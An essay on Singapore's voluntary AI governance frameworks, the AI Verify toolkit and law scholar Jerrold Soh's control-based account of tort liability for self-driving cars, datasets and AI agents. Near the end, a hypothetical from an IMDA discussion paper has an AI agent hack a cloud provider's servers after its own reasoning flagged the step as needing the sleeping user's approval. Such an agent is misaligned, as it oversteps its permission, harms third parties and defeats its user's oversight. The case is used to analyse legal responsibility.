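# Jerrold Soh on Singapore's approach to AI governance

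## How does Singapore govern AI, and what part has Jerrold Soh played?

Singapore has no general statute on artificial intelligence. Its government publishes voluntary frameworks, which carry no legal penalties of their own, and offers companies free software for testing their AI systems. It leaves disputes over harm largely to laws that existed before AI. Jerrold Soh, an assistant professor of law at Singapore Management University (SMU), has written about these disputes. His field is tort, the branch of private law under which an injured person can claim compensation, and he asks who should be held responsible when an AI system contributed to an injury.

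Most of the guidance comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which is a regulator but also has a statutory duty to promote the digital economy. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, think this double role has probably suited Singapore's habit of working out rules with industry. IMDA also acts as the country's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), and the earliest framework carries the PDPC's name.

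### The voluntary frameworks

Singapore released its first Model AI Governance Framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019, and a second edition on 21 January 2020. The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), is for companies that deploy AI at scale rather than those whose office software has simply gained an AI feature.

PDPC starts from two principles. Decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should put human well-being and safety first. PDPC concedes that nobody can achieve perfect explainability or fairness, so it asks companies to get as close as they can. Its practical advice covers four areas.

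One is internal governance. A company should decide which people answer for each stage of an AI project, train them, and add AI risks to its existing risk management. PDPC cites the example of Mastercard, which scores each proposed AI project for risk, sends high-risk projects to a governance council, and lets low-risk ones go straight to development.

The most distinctive advice concerns how closely humans should supervise the system. The company estimates how likely a wrong decision is to harm someone and how bad the harm would be, and then chooses among three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system only recommends, as when a doctor consults AI about an unfamiliar condition but makes the diagnosis. With a human over the loop, a person monitors the system and can take control. With the human out of the loop, the system acts alone. In PDPC's example, an online shop that recommends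 food products can leave humans out, because the customer still decides what to buy and a bad recommendation does little harm. PDPC warns against relying on likelihood and severity alone. A company might also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether the system works too fast for a human to supervise, as in high-speed trading. For safety-critical systems, PDPC wants a person to be able to take over or, failing that, a way to shut the system down safely.

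The remaining two areas are operations and communication. For operations, a company should know where its data came from and check its models for bias. For communication, it should disclose that it uses AI and give people a way to ask for a review of a decision, according to *AI Verify*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank.

The framework is not binding, and companies may adopt the parts that suit them. Adopting it does not excuse them from existing law, though PDPC suggests that it will help them demonstrate sound practices in handling data. PDPC also leaves the legal liabilities associated with AI out of the framework. It calls them pertinent but proposes that others explore them separately, for instance at a research centre in SMU's law school, where Soh teaches.

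Later frameworks responded to new types of AI. In May 2024, IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, finalised a Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, which covers systems that produce text, images and other content. Its nine headings include accountability, incident reporting and content provenance (how to tell where content came from). Allen and colleagues note that the framework raises no-fault insurance as a possible safety net for people harmed by AI. They also make the fair criticism that the need for a separate framework somewhat undermines PDPC's claim that the original applied regardless of the type of technology.

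On 22 January 2026 IMDA added a framework for AI agents, systems that plan and take actions over several steps with limited human involvement. An agent can change a customer database or make a payment, so its mistakes may take effect before anyone reviews them. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists four things IMDA wants organisations to do: assess and limit risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, install technical controls, and enable end users to act responsibly. In practice, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI*, that means restricting which tools and data an agent can reach, setting points at which a human must approve its next step, and monitoring it after launch. IMDA recommends the approval points as a guard against automation bias, people's tendency to over-trust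 a system that has worked well so far. They may not be enough, since an approver who already over-trusts the agent is a weak check on it.

This framework is also voluntary, but the law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

### An AI Verify assessment, step by step

AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework and software toolkit, is meant to give companies that follow guidance evidence they can show sceptical customers. IMDA and PDPC launched it as a pilot on 25 May 2022. The official announcement, the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), lists ten early participants, including Google, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines. On 7 June 2023, IMDA announced the AI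 Verify Foundation, and the toolkit became open source. Lai, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)*, describe the foundation as a not-for-profit subsidiary that involves outside programmers and companies in developing the tools.

For example, a bank might use the toolkit to test a model that predicts which borrowers will default. It would first load the model, a set of test data, and the correct answers for those data (the "ground truth"), as the user guide, AI Verify Foundation's *4. Select Testing Dataset*, specifies. The bank would run the software on its own systems, so it would not have to give anyone its model or its customers' data.

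The assessment covers eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and a broad one about benefit to society and the environment. Only three of these have technical tests. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the toolkit's documentation, explains how these tests work. They all treat the model as a black box, looking at what goes in and what comes out.

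- **Explainability.** The toolkit estimates how much each input, such as income or loan size, contributed to the model's predictions. One of its methods, Shapley values, comes from game theory, where it serves to divide a joint result among the players who produced it.
- **Robustness.** The toolkit alters the test data in ways designed to make the model change its answers, and compares accuracy before and after.
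- **Fairness.** The bank picks a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and a measure of error. The toolkit then compares how the model does for each group.

The rest of the toolkit consists of 85 process checks, which the company answers with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". "Yes" means that it has documents to prove it. For example, one check requires evidence that the company told the relevant people that its product uses AI. The three principles with technical tests also have process checks.

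The testing produces a summary report, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) gives a good idea of how useful one is. It covers an invented company with a mock credit-risk model. The first page of results shows that three out of three technical tests ran successfully, which means only that the software finished running. The model predicted defaults correctly 50% of the time, about the same as a coin toss on evenly split cases, and its accuracy fell to 26% on the altered data. On the two fairness measures chosen, the gap between the gender groups was never more than 0.04, and the company itself decides whether that is acceptable. Of the 85 process checks, the company answered yes to 32, no to 29 and not applicable to 24. On explainability, it declined to show any preference for models that can explain their decisions, and gave no reason. The report recommends improvements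 but has no further consequences.

The designers intended this. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that the toolkit sets no ethical standards and so has no pass or fail. The ministry's launch announcement adds that testing does not guarantee that a system is safe or free from risk and bias. The report gives readers a set of measurements and the company's answers about its own documents. An outside auditor can use the same toolkit, which would make the answers more credible, but companies don't have to hire one.

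The pilot toolkit could not test generative AI. The current version of the framework, dated 29 May 2025 in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, covers generative systems and now has 106 process checks. A separate tool, Project Moonshot, tests applications that run on language models, using benchmark questions and adversarial prompts. The Foundation also accredits firms that test AI for others, for twelve months at a time. According to the Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this accreditation covers only a firm's competence in technical testing, not process audits or ongoing monitoring.

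### Why guidance and not a statute

Officials set out their reasons in Ethos' *Governing AI* (2025), an article for Singapore's public servants. They argue that AI moves too fast for a single set of rules and that nobody can foresee every risk. They also say that a law passed too early might be ineffective or have drawbacks, and they want any regulation to be practical and enforceable. They do not rule out a general AI law and promise to keep assessing the need for one.

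Outside observers add reasons that officials put less bluntly. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the government hopes AI will bring growth, which heavy regulation might stifle, and that a country as small as Singapore mostly has to accept AI rules set elsewhere. Allen and colleagues add that the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI differently, and that a small importer of technology can avoid clashing with any of them by writing no hard rules. They also think Singapore can wait because its government can legislate quickly when it wants to, which is less true elsewhere. But they doubt that voluntary compliance will provide enough accountability as AI spreads.

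The officials' other main argument is that existing law already deals with some of the harms. Their examples are online falsehoods, biased treatment at work and threats to distribute intimate images. None of them involves an AI system physically injuring someone, or a business losing money because an agent made a mistake. The officials themselves accept that dealing with harm afterwards is quite different from preventing it.

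Allen and colleagues write that victims of injuries and losses of this kind can sue under the general law, in tort or contract or under statutes on the sale of goods, but that Singapore has no product liability laws. Victims therefore rely heavily on negligence, the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom one owed it. The main alternative is strict liability, which does not require proof of fault. If a delivery robot knocked down a pedestrian, a claim in negligence would require the pedestrian to show that some person or company was careless. Under strict liability, the pedestrian would only have to show that the robot caused the injury and that the rule makes the defendant responsible for it. The voluntary frameworks do not specify which of the two should apply.

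Ministers have sounded less settled on how to govern AI during 2026. In June the government was still turning to a voluntary tool, as Goh (2026) reported in *Singapore taking first steps on ‘nutrition label’ for AI apps*. By September the digital minister, Josephine Teo, was suggesting that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, according to Lee (2026) in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. In October CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was looking at firmer protections as systems become more autonomous. In November a senior minister of state, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament that work on safeguards and standards for agents was under way, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

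### Soh's training, appointments and method

Soh brings an unusual mix of skills to that question. He has degrees in law and economics from the National University of Singapore and a master's in law from Harvard, where his thesis dealt with drawing causal conclusions from legal texts (Singapore Management University, 2026). He learned web development before law school. He joined SMU as a lecturer in 2018, became an assistant professor in 2020, and teaches tort, business law, and law and technology. Much of his research uses statistics and software to study court decisions. His work on liability, a smaller part of his research, is what bears on the gap PDPC left.

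His official roles are on the legal side as well. In 2024 and 2025 he sat on the robotics and AI subcommittee of the Law Reform Committee at the Singapore Academy of Law (SAL), a statutory body whose committee proposes changes to the law. In 2026 he joined IMDA's working group on legal responsibility for AI agents. The university's list, updated in May 2026, includes no role for him in drafting the Model Frameworks and no publication devoted to AI Verify. But he has helped to describe Singapore's approach. Allen and colleagues class it as "quasi-regulation", meaning that government influences what businesses do without formal regulation. They take that definition from a draft chapter Soh wrote with two co-authors.

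In an interview, Future Lawyers' *Law & Tech* (2023), Soh said, "My approach to research almost always starts from technology." He tries to find the features of a technology that really challenge existing law. To do this, he reads the scientific papers rather than the press coverage, and he sees himself as translating those papers for lawyers. He has little patience for legal writing on AI that relies on science fiction.

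When asked about biased courts, Soh first separated discrimination based on attributes such as race from cognitive biases, such as judges' sentencing more leniently after lunch. He thought AI was most promising for detecting bias, because machine learning is mostly complex statistics and is good at spotting outliers. Such a system could quickly flag a judge whose sentences are consistently harsher than those of other judges, but it could not establish why. The judge might be reckless, or might have been assigned all the serious cases, so people would have to investigate before drawing a conclusion. He reasoned in the same way about AI that produces racist output. If training on some data makes a model racist, he said, then the data are racist, and so is the system that produced them.

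## How does Soh think the law should assign responsibility for harm done with AI?

Soh thinks the law should assign responsibility to the people and companies who shaped an AI system's risks, rather than to the system itself, and that negligence law can already do most of this. He first developed the idea for self-driving cars and later extended it to AI systems in general and to training data.

Motor accident law in Singapore, as in Hong Kong and largely in Britain, rests on negligence, and the careless person is usually a driver. If software drives the car, the victim may seem to have nobody to sue. Many legal scholars therefore wanted substantial reform, and some proposed forms of strict liability. Soh (2021) replied in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles* that existing law works better for self-driving cars than they thought.

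### Control over risk

In Soh's view, drivers were liable because they controlled the vehicle, not simply because they were drivers. When cars replaced horses, American courts applied the rules they had developed for horse-drawn carriages. A 1919 treatise on automobile law placed liability on whoever had "control" of the vehicle's movements, normally the chauffeur but sometimes also an employer. On this reasoning, a court should ask who controls a self-driving car, and a claim need not fail because the car has no driver.

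A lot depends on what "control" means. To an engineer, it means choosing inputs that produce a desired physical result, as when a driver turns the wheel to change direction. In that sense, nobody controls a car while its software is driving. Soh reads the court decisions as using a broader sense, in which a person controls something if they are in a position to determine the risk of harm it poses to others.

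Soh draws his precedents from outside motoring. In the Australian case *Perre v Apand*, a company supplied infected seed potatoes to a farm for an experiment, and neighbouring farmers lost money because Western Australia barred potatoes grown near the infection. The company owed the neighbours a duty of care, partly because it controlled the experiment and its location, even though it had not planted the seed or written the import rule. In the English case *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council*, a council was liable for abuse by foster parents. It did not supervise their daily care of the child, but it could approve them, inspect them and remove the child. The fostering case is more useful for AI because the court found that the council had control even though foster parents are as autonomous as anyone.

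On this definition, several parties control a self-driving car. The manufacturer controls the hardware risks, such as a faulty laser sensor. If the sensor misses a pedestrian and the software, working from bad data, drives on, the remaining question is whether the software developer also contributed to the risk.

The developer decides how much to train the system, how strictly to test it and whether to release it. Some lawyers object that machine learning is a "black box" that even its makers cannot understand. Soh answers that in engineering, the term describes a system that people can control from outside without understanding how it works inside.

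A company running a fleet of robotaxis chooses its vehicles, can monitor them remotely and decides whether to put a safety driver in each one. If it uses a safety driver, it may have to pay for that driver's carelessness. Soh thinks it would be absurd for a company to be in a better legal position after saving money by leaving the safety driver out. The customer may also have some control. Tesla let users choose how far the car could depart from the speed limit and how abruptly it changed lanes, and named the most extreme setting "Mad Max". Someone who picks that setting should arguably bear some or all of the cost of a resulting crash.

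Under Soh's control account, so many parties count as controllers that, as he puts it, "in some sense, everyone is a driver", but the account does not establish which of them should pay first. He presents this as an opportunity for each legal system to choose according to its own policies. Australia's transport commission decided to treat the company that certifies the driving software as the one in control, while Britain passed a law making insurers strictly liable. Policymakers made both decisions, so the control account leaves more for them to decide than its defence of existing law might suggest.

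### How control differs from negligence and product liability

In January 2019, Soh gave a talk called "Products Liability versus Negligence for Automated Vehicle Accidents". By May the title had changed to "Tort Liability and Control in the Automated Vehicle Context" (Singapore Management University, 2023), a change that fits the article that followed.

The choice between negligence and product liability determines whether a victim must prove carelessness or, typically, a defect in the product. Control concerns whose conduct to examine and is not a third type of liability. It also covers people whom product liability would usually miss, such as the customer who chose "Mad Max". Soh aims his argument at fault-based systems but works through it only for negligence. This focus suits Singapore, which relies heavily on negligence and has no dedicated strict liability regime for defective products.

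### One crash, worked through

Soh tests the account on early American lawsuits, assuming the plaintiffs' allegations are true. One crash led to two of these suits. A man named Huang was travelling on a highway with his Tesla's Autopilot engaged when, near an exit, the car steered left out of its lane and into a concrete barrier. It then bounced back onto the highway and hit another car, whose driver also sued. Autopilot was a partial system that needed human supervision, but Soh thinks the same reasoning holds for fully automated cars.

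A court would first ask whether Tesla owed the victims a duty of care. Tesla could not have foreseen that this car would swerve at this barrier, but it only had to foresee that building the car carelessly could injure someone in Huang's position. Soh argues that AI's unpredictability makes harm from careless building more foreseeable, because everyone knows that these systems sometimes behave unexpectedly.

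The victims would then have to show that Tesla was careless, and they probably have no evidence of what happened inside the software. Soh suggests a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer carelessness from the accident. It has three conditions:

- Nobody can explain what caused the accident.
- Such accidents do not ordinarily happen without carelessness by the defendant.
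- The cause was under the defendant's exclusive control.

On the second condition, if Tesla replies that a carefully built car might still drive into a concrete barrier, it comes close to admitting that such cars are dangerous however well they are made. On the third, Soh argues that a software malfunction is under the maker's exclusive control if nobody has modified the car or maintained it badly since the sale. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) had already challenged the growing consensus that negligence law could not handle robot crashes.

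The next issue is causation, since it may be impossible to say whether more careful development would have prevented the swerve. Soh points out that when science cannot settle the matter, courts have sometimes relaxed the usual test and asked instead whether the defendant materially contributed to the harm or to the risk of it. If several parties were careless, the court could divide liability among them.

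Soh draws on *Wright v Lodge* to explain how courts should divide responsibility. In that case, a lorry hit a broken-down car that another driver had negligently left on the road, then spun into oncoming traffic. The court attributed the resulting injuries entirely to the lorry driver, whose speed and recklessness had created the risk that materialised. In the Tesla crash, a court would similarly ask whether the maker or the person in the driver's seat had more control over the risk of leaving the lane. Soh does not suggest percentages, nor does he specify the standard of care that a reasonable manufacturer, developer, operator or user should meet, without which a court cannot decide who was careless.

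A duty of care is probably easier to establish for cars than for general-purpose AI, because a car has one main use and everyone knows how it can hurt people. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on English law, considered foundation models, the large models that other companies build products on. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, it thought that a victim might struggle to show that the maker of such a model could foresee a particular use, because the model has so many possible uses. Liability for negligence would then be more likely to fall on the companies that build or deploy applications. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also favours negligence for such models, but wants courts to widen the duty of care to cover some economic and emotional injuries, which judges have yet to do.

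### Why "autonomous" is a misleading word

In *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* (2023), Soh argues that lawyers who would object that nobody can control an autonomous system are mistaken about what AI is. He borrows his terms from psychology, where a dispositional explanation attributes behaviour to the actor's character and a situational one attributes it to the circumstances. In a June 2023 blog post, *Attributing Legal Consequences to and from AI Systems*, he gives the example of a student failing a test, which we might blame on laziness or on the test being unfair. Psychologists generally agree that people attribute behaviour to character too readily.

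Soh argues that lawyers do the same with AI, a habit he calls legal dispositionism. Once they say that "the AI was driving", the system seems to be responsible. But it is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so the law seems to have a gap. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed to fill this gap by making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. In 2020 it decided that this was unnecessary, because what AI systems do is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Parliament had changed how it described the technology, which had not become any simpler in those three years.

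Soh backs the later description with a toy example, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. A programmer could write the formula by hand:

score = 2 × past convictions + 3 × violent convictions + 1 × age at first conviction

With machine learning, the program starts from arbitrary weights, often zero, predicts the outcomes of past cases, and adjusts the weights according to its errors. It might end up with 1.0, 1.5 and −0.1 in place of 2, 3 and 1. People chose the data, the learning method and the task, even though nobody typed in those numbers. A large neural network may have billions of weights, which makes it very hard to explain. Soh insists that this makes the network opaque but does not make it autonomous. Most people also find the legal system opaque, but nobody concludes from this that it should be a legal person.

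Some of Soh's argument is dated. He wrote that AI systems could not act beyond their programming, and that the chatbot Sophia, which had announced it would destroy humans, could only produce text, but AI agents can now also take actions. Soh limited his argument to the systems in use and development when he wrote, and its core does not depend on Sophia, since people still choose an agent's task, tools and permissions. But it becomes harder to connect a particular injury to one of those human choices as an agent chooses more steps for itself.

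The paper ends with a procedure for courts. Suppose a developer sells a delivery robot to a shop, the robot knocks down a pedestrian, and the developer says that it acted autonomously. The court should first establish what the robot technically is, and Soh thinks it fair to make the developer prove its autonomy. Whatever it finds, the court should then identify everyone who shaped the robot's behaviour, including the shop if it used the robot somewhere the developer had expressly warned against. The court could divide liability in proportion to their contributions, judging each party in light of what the others did and what the science of the time allowed. Where a legal consequence cannot be divided, as with a contract, it might go to whoever contributed most.

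On this view, lawyers mainly need to change how they think about AI, and existing doctrines can mostly stay. In his blog post, Soh still wants regulation to address the providers, operators and users of AI systems, and warns that failing to regulate them would be "missing the forest for a few imaginary trees".

### Training data and the choice of description

If training data largely determine what a system does, the people who supply the data have some control over the system's risks. *Duties for datasets* (Soh, 2023) considers whether dataset providers should owe a duty of care to people harmed by systems trained on their data. This goes further than *Building Legal Datasets* (Soh, 2021), which urged machine-learning researchers to count legality as part of a dataset's quality but was mainly concerned with data protection.

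He argues that imposing duties only on providers of AI systems does not produce enough safeguards, and that duties on dataset providers would encourage them to prepare data more carefully. His case studies are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and OpenAI's GPT language models. He considers a duty more appropriate where the provider intends the data for a risky use, actively influences what the system produces, and publishes without safety restrictions or warnings, and he does not propose that everyone who publishes data should be liable. As with cars, he tries to fit these duties within existing tort law.

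Soh (2025), in *AI characterisations and their legal implications*, returns to how lawyers describe AI. His 2023 paper used defamation cases about Google's search engine to show why the description matters. An English judge stressed that web-crawling robots had done all the work without human input, and held that Google had not published the defamatory material. An Australian judge stressed that Google had designed its systems to produce such results, and held that it could be a publisher. Soh acknowledges that the facts also differed, because Google had notice of the material in the Australian case. A more recent American case, *Garcia v Character Technologies*, raised the question whether an AI application is a "product", which matters because product liability applies only to products. Sayidali reads the court's early rulings as a sign that existing law is flexible enough to deal with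 harm from AI.

The 2025 chapter seems less firm than the 2023 paper. In 2023, Soh held that the situational description was more accurate. In 2025, he argues that several plausible descriptions will always be available, and asks regulators and judges to choose among them deliberately, with the legal outcome they want in mind. He is candid about how courts work, but this position weakens his case against calling AI systems autonomous, because a judge who wanted to protect developers could deliberately choose that description.

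### When the victim cannot prove fault

The strongest objection to all this is that an injured pedestrian with a good legal claim may still lose in practice, because the company holds the code, the training records and the test results. In 2021 Soh called the difficulty of tracing a crash to faulty hardware a factual rather than a legal problem, and noted that researchers can explain a black box by probing it with different inputs. By 2023 he accepted that opacity hampers victims who must prove a specific software defect and identify who was at fault. He added that the explanations researchers can generate are often not the kind the law requires.

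*Res ipsa loquitur* is his best answer, though he claims only that it would ease the problem. It suits cars that drive into concrete barriers. It would help much less when a medical AI system misdiagnoses someone, because even carefully built systems make some mistakes, so one wrong diagnosis does not imply carelessness. The doctrine's condition of exclusive control is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his account, because it becomes harder to meet as more parties share control of a system. This is hardly a problem with Tesla, which made both the car and its software, but it would be with an AI agent that one company built on another's model and a third company deployed.

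Under his other answers, victims would still have to prove that someone was careless. Material contribution helps a victim who cannot tell which of several careless parties caused the harm. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, one of the cases Soh cites, workers had developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. They could not show which exposure was responsible, but it was clear that the employers had been careless. A victim of an AI system may be unable to prove carelessness at all. Making developers prove their claims of autonomy would deprive them of an excuse, but it would not show that they were careless.

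Soh concedes that his kind of inquiry may be more complex and expensive than courts are used to. He says this may support a more radical move to no-fault compensation, paid for by the companies involved in making and running AI systems, but he leaves the idea for future work. It is his only answer that would spare victims from proving fault, and it would almost certainly need legislation.

Soh draws a similar lesson from the history of motor accidents in his 2021 article. Negligence law adapted to the car without much trouble, but victims who won expensive lawsuits often found that the driver could not pay. The United Kingdom responded in 1930 by making insurance compulsory, though victims still had to prove negligence. Today many claims settle without a trial because insurers can use rules of thumb, and Singapore's courts have published a guide to how fault is usually divided in common types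 of accident. Soh argues that someone must work out who is at fault when automated vehicles crash before anyone can write such a guide for them.

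## What have Singapore's law reform studies proposed, and how do they compare with Soh's views?

While Soh was developing his account of control, the Law Reform Committee of the Singapore Academy of Law (SAL) was studying crashes involving self-driving cars. In September 2020 it published a report on who should pay when such a car injures someone, and a report on criminal liability followed. The committee mostly laid out options for lawmakers. The firmest proposal came from a group of lawyers SAL consulted in 2026, who wanted the company operating the car to pay the victim first and argue about fault afterwards. Their proposal is largely compatible with Soh's account, which leaves open who should pay first, but he and the lawyers differ over no-fault compensation.

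Yeong (2026), in *Law Reform in Practice*, traces SAL's law reform role to the 1988 statute that created it. The authorities decide whether to act on its committee's recommendations.

### The four reports and Soh's connection to them

The committee's robotics and AI subcommittee produced four reports between July 2020 and February 2021. They are not Soh's work. He joined the subcommittee only in 2024, and his Singapore Management University publication list includes no law reform report. But he has a forthcoming book chapter with Yeong, now SAL's chief executive, who sat on the subcommittee when it published the last report.

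In one of its two reports of July 2020, the committee discusses ethical principles for lawmakers adapting laws to AI. Many of these draw on documents from the United Kingdom, the European Parliament, Australia, Japan and the United States, according to CMS Law-Now's *SAL Law Reform Committee Reports on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Singapore Academy of Law explains in its overview of the series that the committee did not argue for any particular level of intervention because that would depend on the technology and the sector. In the other report, the committee considers whether Singapore's data laws encourage people to build and share databases while protecting individual rights. Neither report has much to do with liability, and Soh's later work on the duties of dataset providers deals with a different problem from the report on data laws.

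The third report is the closest to Soh's field. In *Attribution of civil liability for accidents involving automated cars*, Chen, Lim and Lim (2020) consider how to attribute liability for crashes and the problems of applying existing law. SAL hoped the report would help policymakers find a scheme that encouraged the technology and still gave victims effective redress.

### Who should pay first after a crash

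Singapore will soon have to choose such a scheme. On 4 May 2026 the Ministry of Transport opened a consultation on a law for autonomous vehicles, and the government plans to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027. SAL invited 16 lawyers to discuss the proposals on 19 May. Some specialised in personal injury and insurance, others in data protection and cybersecurity. The Singapore Academy of Law (2026) sent the ministry a response on 30 June that reports their views and expressly does not represent SAL's own position. It names 14 of the 16, and Soh is not among them.

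The ministry expects companies to run the vehicles in fleets, with no private owners. Suppose a driverless taxi hits a cyclist. The injury lawyers did not want the cyclist to have to work out whether the manufacturer, the software supplier, the dealer or the operator was at fault, especially as some of these companies might have no office in Singapore. Most of them wanted the fleet operator, backed by compulsory insurance, to pay first. The cyclist would only have to show that the taxi caused the injury. The claim would stand even if a software fault or a hacker had caused the crash, though the cyclist's own carelessness could still affect it. The operator could then try to recover the money from its suppliers. Some of the data and cybersecurity lawyers disagreed that the operator should pay first by default.

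The injury lawyers also considered several other ideas, and mostly turned them down:

- A legal presumption to help victims prove their case seemed unnecessary to most of them, because victims would no longer have to prove fault.
- Safe harbours, which would shield companies from civil claims in specified circumstances, would weaken victims' protection.
- A separate insurance system for autonomous vehicles would create complications and uncertainty for victims.
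- Self-insurance would let a company set up a poorly funded local subsidiary and close it, leaving victims with nobody to pay them.
- A no-fault compensation scheme might attract fraudulent claims, encourage carelessness and make insurance too expensive.

The last objection is hard to reconcile with the injury lawyers' main proposal, since an operator that must pay whenever its vehicle causes an injury pays regardless of fault. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that drew on SAL's 2020 cars report, treats making one party pay first and then recover from those at fault as a form of strict liability. Yet the lawyers wanted to keep the current fault-based regime. They may have meant that fault should still determine which company ultimately pays. Whoever drafts the bill will have to clarify this, because the response does not.

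Soh agrees with these lawyers that existing law can handle most of the problem. His reasons for treating a fleet operator as in control resemble those of one data and cybersecurity lawyer, who pointed out that an operator chooses its technology and can control maintenance through its contracts. This lawyer concluded that the law might not need a separate category for the company in charge of the technology. Soh's account gives a reason to keep one, because the developer decides how thoroughly to train and test the software, and an operator with a good maintenance contract may have little say in that.

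The larger difference is in what victims must prove. In Soh's analysis of the Tesla crash, they must establish a duty of care, carelessness and causation, with some help from *res ipsa loquitur*. Under the roundtable's scheme, the victim would be compensated first, and the companies would then argue about these matters among themselves. Soh's ideas about control could still help a court decide how much each company should pay. The scheme also meets the strongest objection to his account, that victims may be unable to get the evidence they need.

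Soh is more open to no-fault compensation than the injury lawyers are. He briefly suggests an industry-funded scheme, but to develop it he would need to answer their worries about fraud and cost, though their response gives no figures for either.

### When an accident might be a crime

Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems* (2021) deals with whether anyone should be prosecuted, which is a separate matter from a victim's claim for compensation. Most crimes require a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge, rashness or negligence. The committee saw little difficulty in principle in holding someone criminally liable for deliberately using an AI system to hurt people, although it wanted lawmakers to check existing offences for gaps.

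Accidents are harder. The committee mentions a 2017 collision in which a Singapore commuter train in automatic mode hit a stationary train, injuring 38 people. Investigators found no human error. The stationary train had unexpectedly lost a protective feature, so the moving train registered it as having three cars instead of six.

Singapore's Penal Code already punishes people who cause death or serious injury through rash or negligent acts. To convict someone of negligence, a court must decide what a reasonable person would have done and whether the accused fell short of that standard. The committee feared that uncertainty about this standard would discourage people from developing or using AI. But it thought it impractical for Parliament to write one standard for every kind of AI system. It examined three other approaches.

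The first was to make AI systems legal persons, so that a court could convict the system itself. Investigators would then not have to find out which component failed and who was responsible for it. The committee was more persuaded by the counterarguments that criminal law exists mainly to influence human behaviour and that it is unclear how a sentence would punish, deter or rehabilitate a machine. Soh took a similar view of electronic persons in civil law two years later. The committee writes about the "increasing autonomy" of AI systems, which is the sort of language Soh criticises. But it also explains that an AI system's decision results from a long chain of causes, including the work of manufacturers and developers, which is close to his own description.

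The Law Reform Committee also considered two offences that the Penal Code Review Committee had suggested in 2018 as a starting point for discussion. One would punish people who rashly or negligently created a risk by making, altering or using a computer program, even if nobody was hurt. The other would require anyone with control over a program to take reasonable steps to stop harm once it appeared. The second offence is the closest in the report to Soh's approach and has the same weakness, because it specifies who must act but not how much they must do. The Law Reform Committee thought that any such offences should probably cover only specific high-risk uses and set out the duties in more detail.

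The third approach borrows from workplace safety law, under which employers and occupiers must take all reasonably practicable measures to prevent harm. For an AI system, this duty might fall on the company best placed to prevent harm, judged by its closeness to the system and its resources. Prosecutors would not have to prove exactly how a particular failure caused the injury. The committee had in mind cases where someone dies or is badly hurt but no individual was at fault, which an offence of negligence would not cover. It warned that the duty would be a heavy burden on defendants and suggested keeping it for exceptional risks. Considering a company's resources goes beyond Soh's test, which depends on who could determine the risk.

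The committee endorsed none of the three for any particular use, and noted that lawmakers could adapt such models to impose regulatory penalties instead of criminal ones. In its 2026 consultation, the transport ministry proposed an offence of providing a defective autonomous vehicle, including its software, aimed at the company in charge of the technology. One lawyer at SAL's roundtable objected that all software needs patching, so almost all of it could count as defective at some point, and that the fleet operator, not the technology company, has to trigger the update. In the lawyer's view, criminal penalties would make more sense if the operator knew about a serious defect and its fix, delayed the fix for a very long time, and someone was hurt. The group reached no consensus on this.

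### An agent that hacks a cloud provider

An AI agent may do many jobs and involve more companies than a self-driving car, which does only one. Between March and May 2026, IMDA convened a group of lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives to discuss who should be responsible when an agent causes harm. The resulting discussion paper covers private law and makes no specific policy recommendations. IMDA lists Soh among the group's 27 members but attributes no view to any of them. The list includes people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all potential defendants in such cases, but no consumer organisation.

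The group tested its ideas on a hypothetical case. Company Y sells a personal assistant agent that can operate a computer as a person would. Its terms of use forbid illegal activities and warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for what it does. A user, Alice, gives the agent access to a document hosted by cloud provider Z that contains her phone number and credit card details. She tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

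Alice then instructs the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document. It hacks into Z's servers, although Z has industry-standard security. The attack disrupts Z's business and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. Before acting, the agent had classed the hack in its written reasoning as a high-impact action that needed Alice's permission, but it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

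To work out who might have been careless, the group began with what each party controlled.

| Party | What it controlled | What it might reasonably have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The underlying model's training, safety tests and limits | Train the model to follow instructions, guard against illegal acts and disclose remaining weaknesses |
| Tooling provider | The software that turned the model's choices into clicks and typing | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful; the tool itself worked properly |
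| Company Y | The agent's design, tools and approval features | Test for unsafe behaviour, give users means of supervision and disclose remaining risks |
| Alice | Her instructions, the data she shared and her supervision | Require approval for risky actions, as she did, and monitor the agent |
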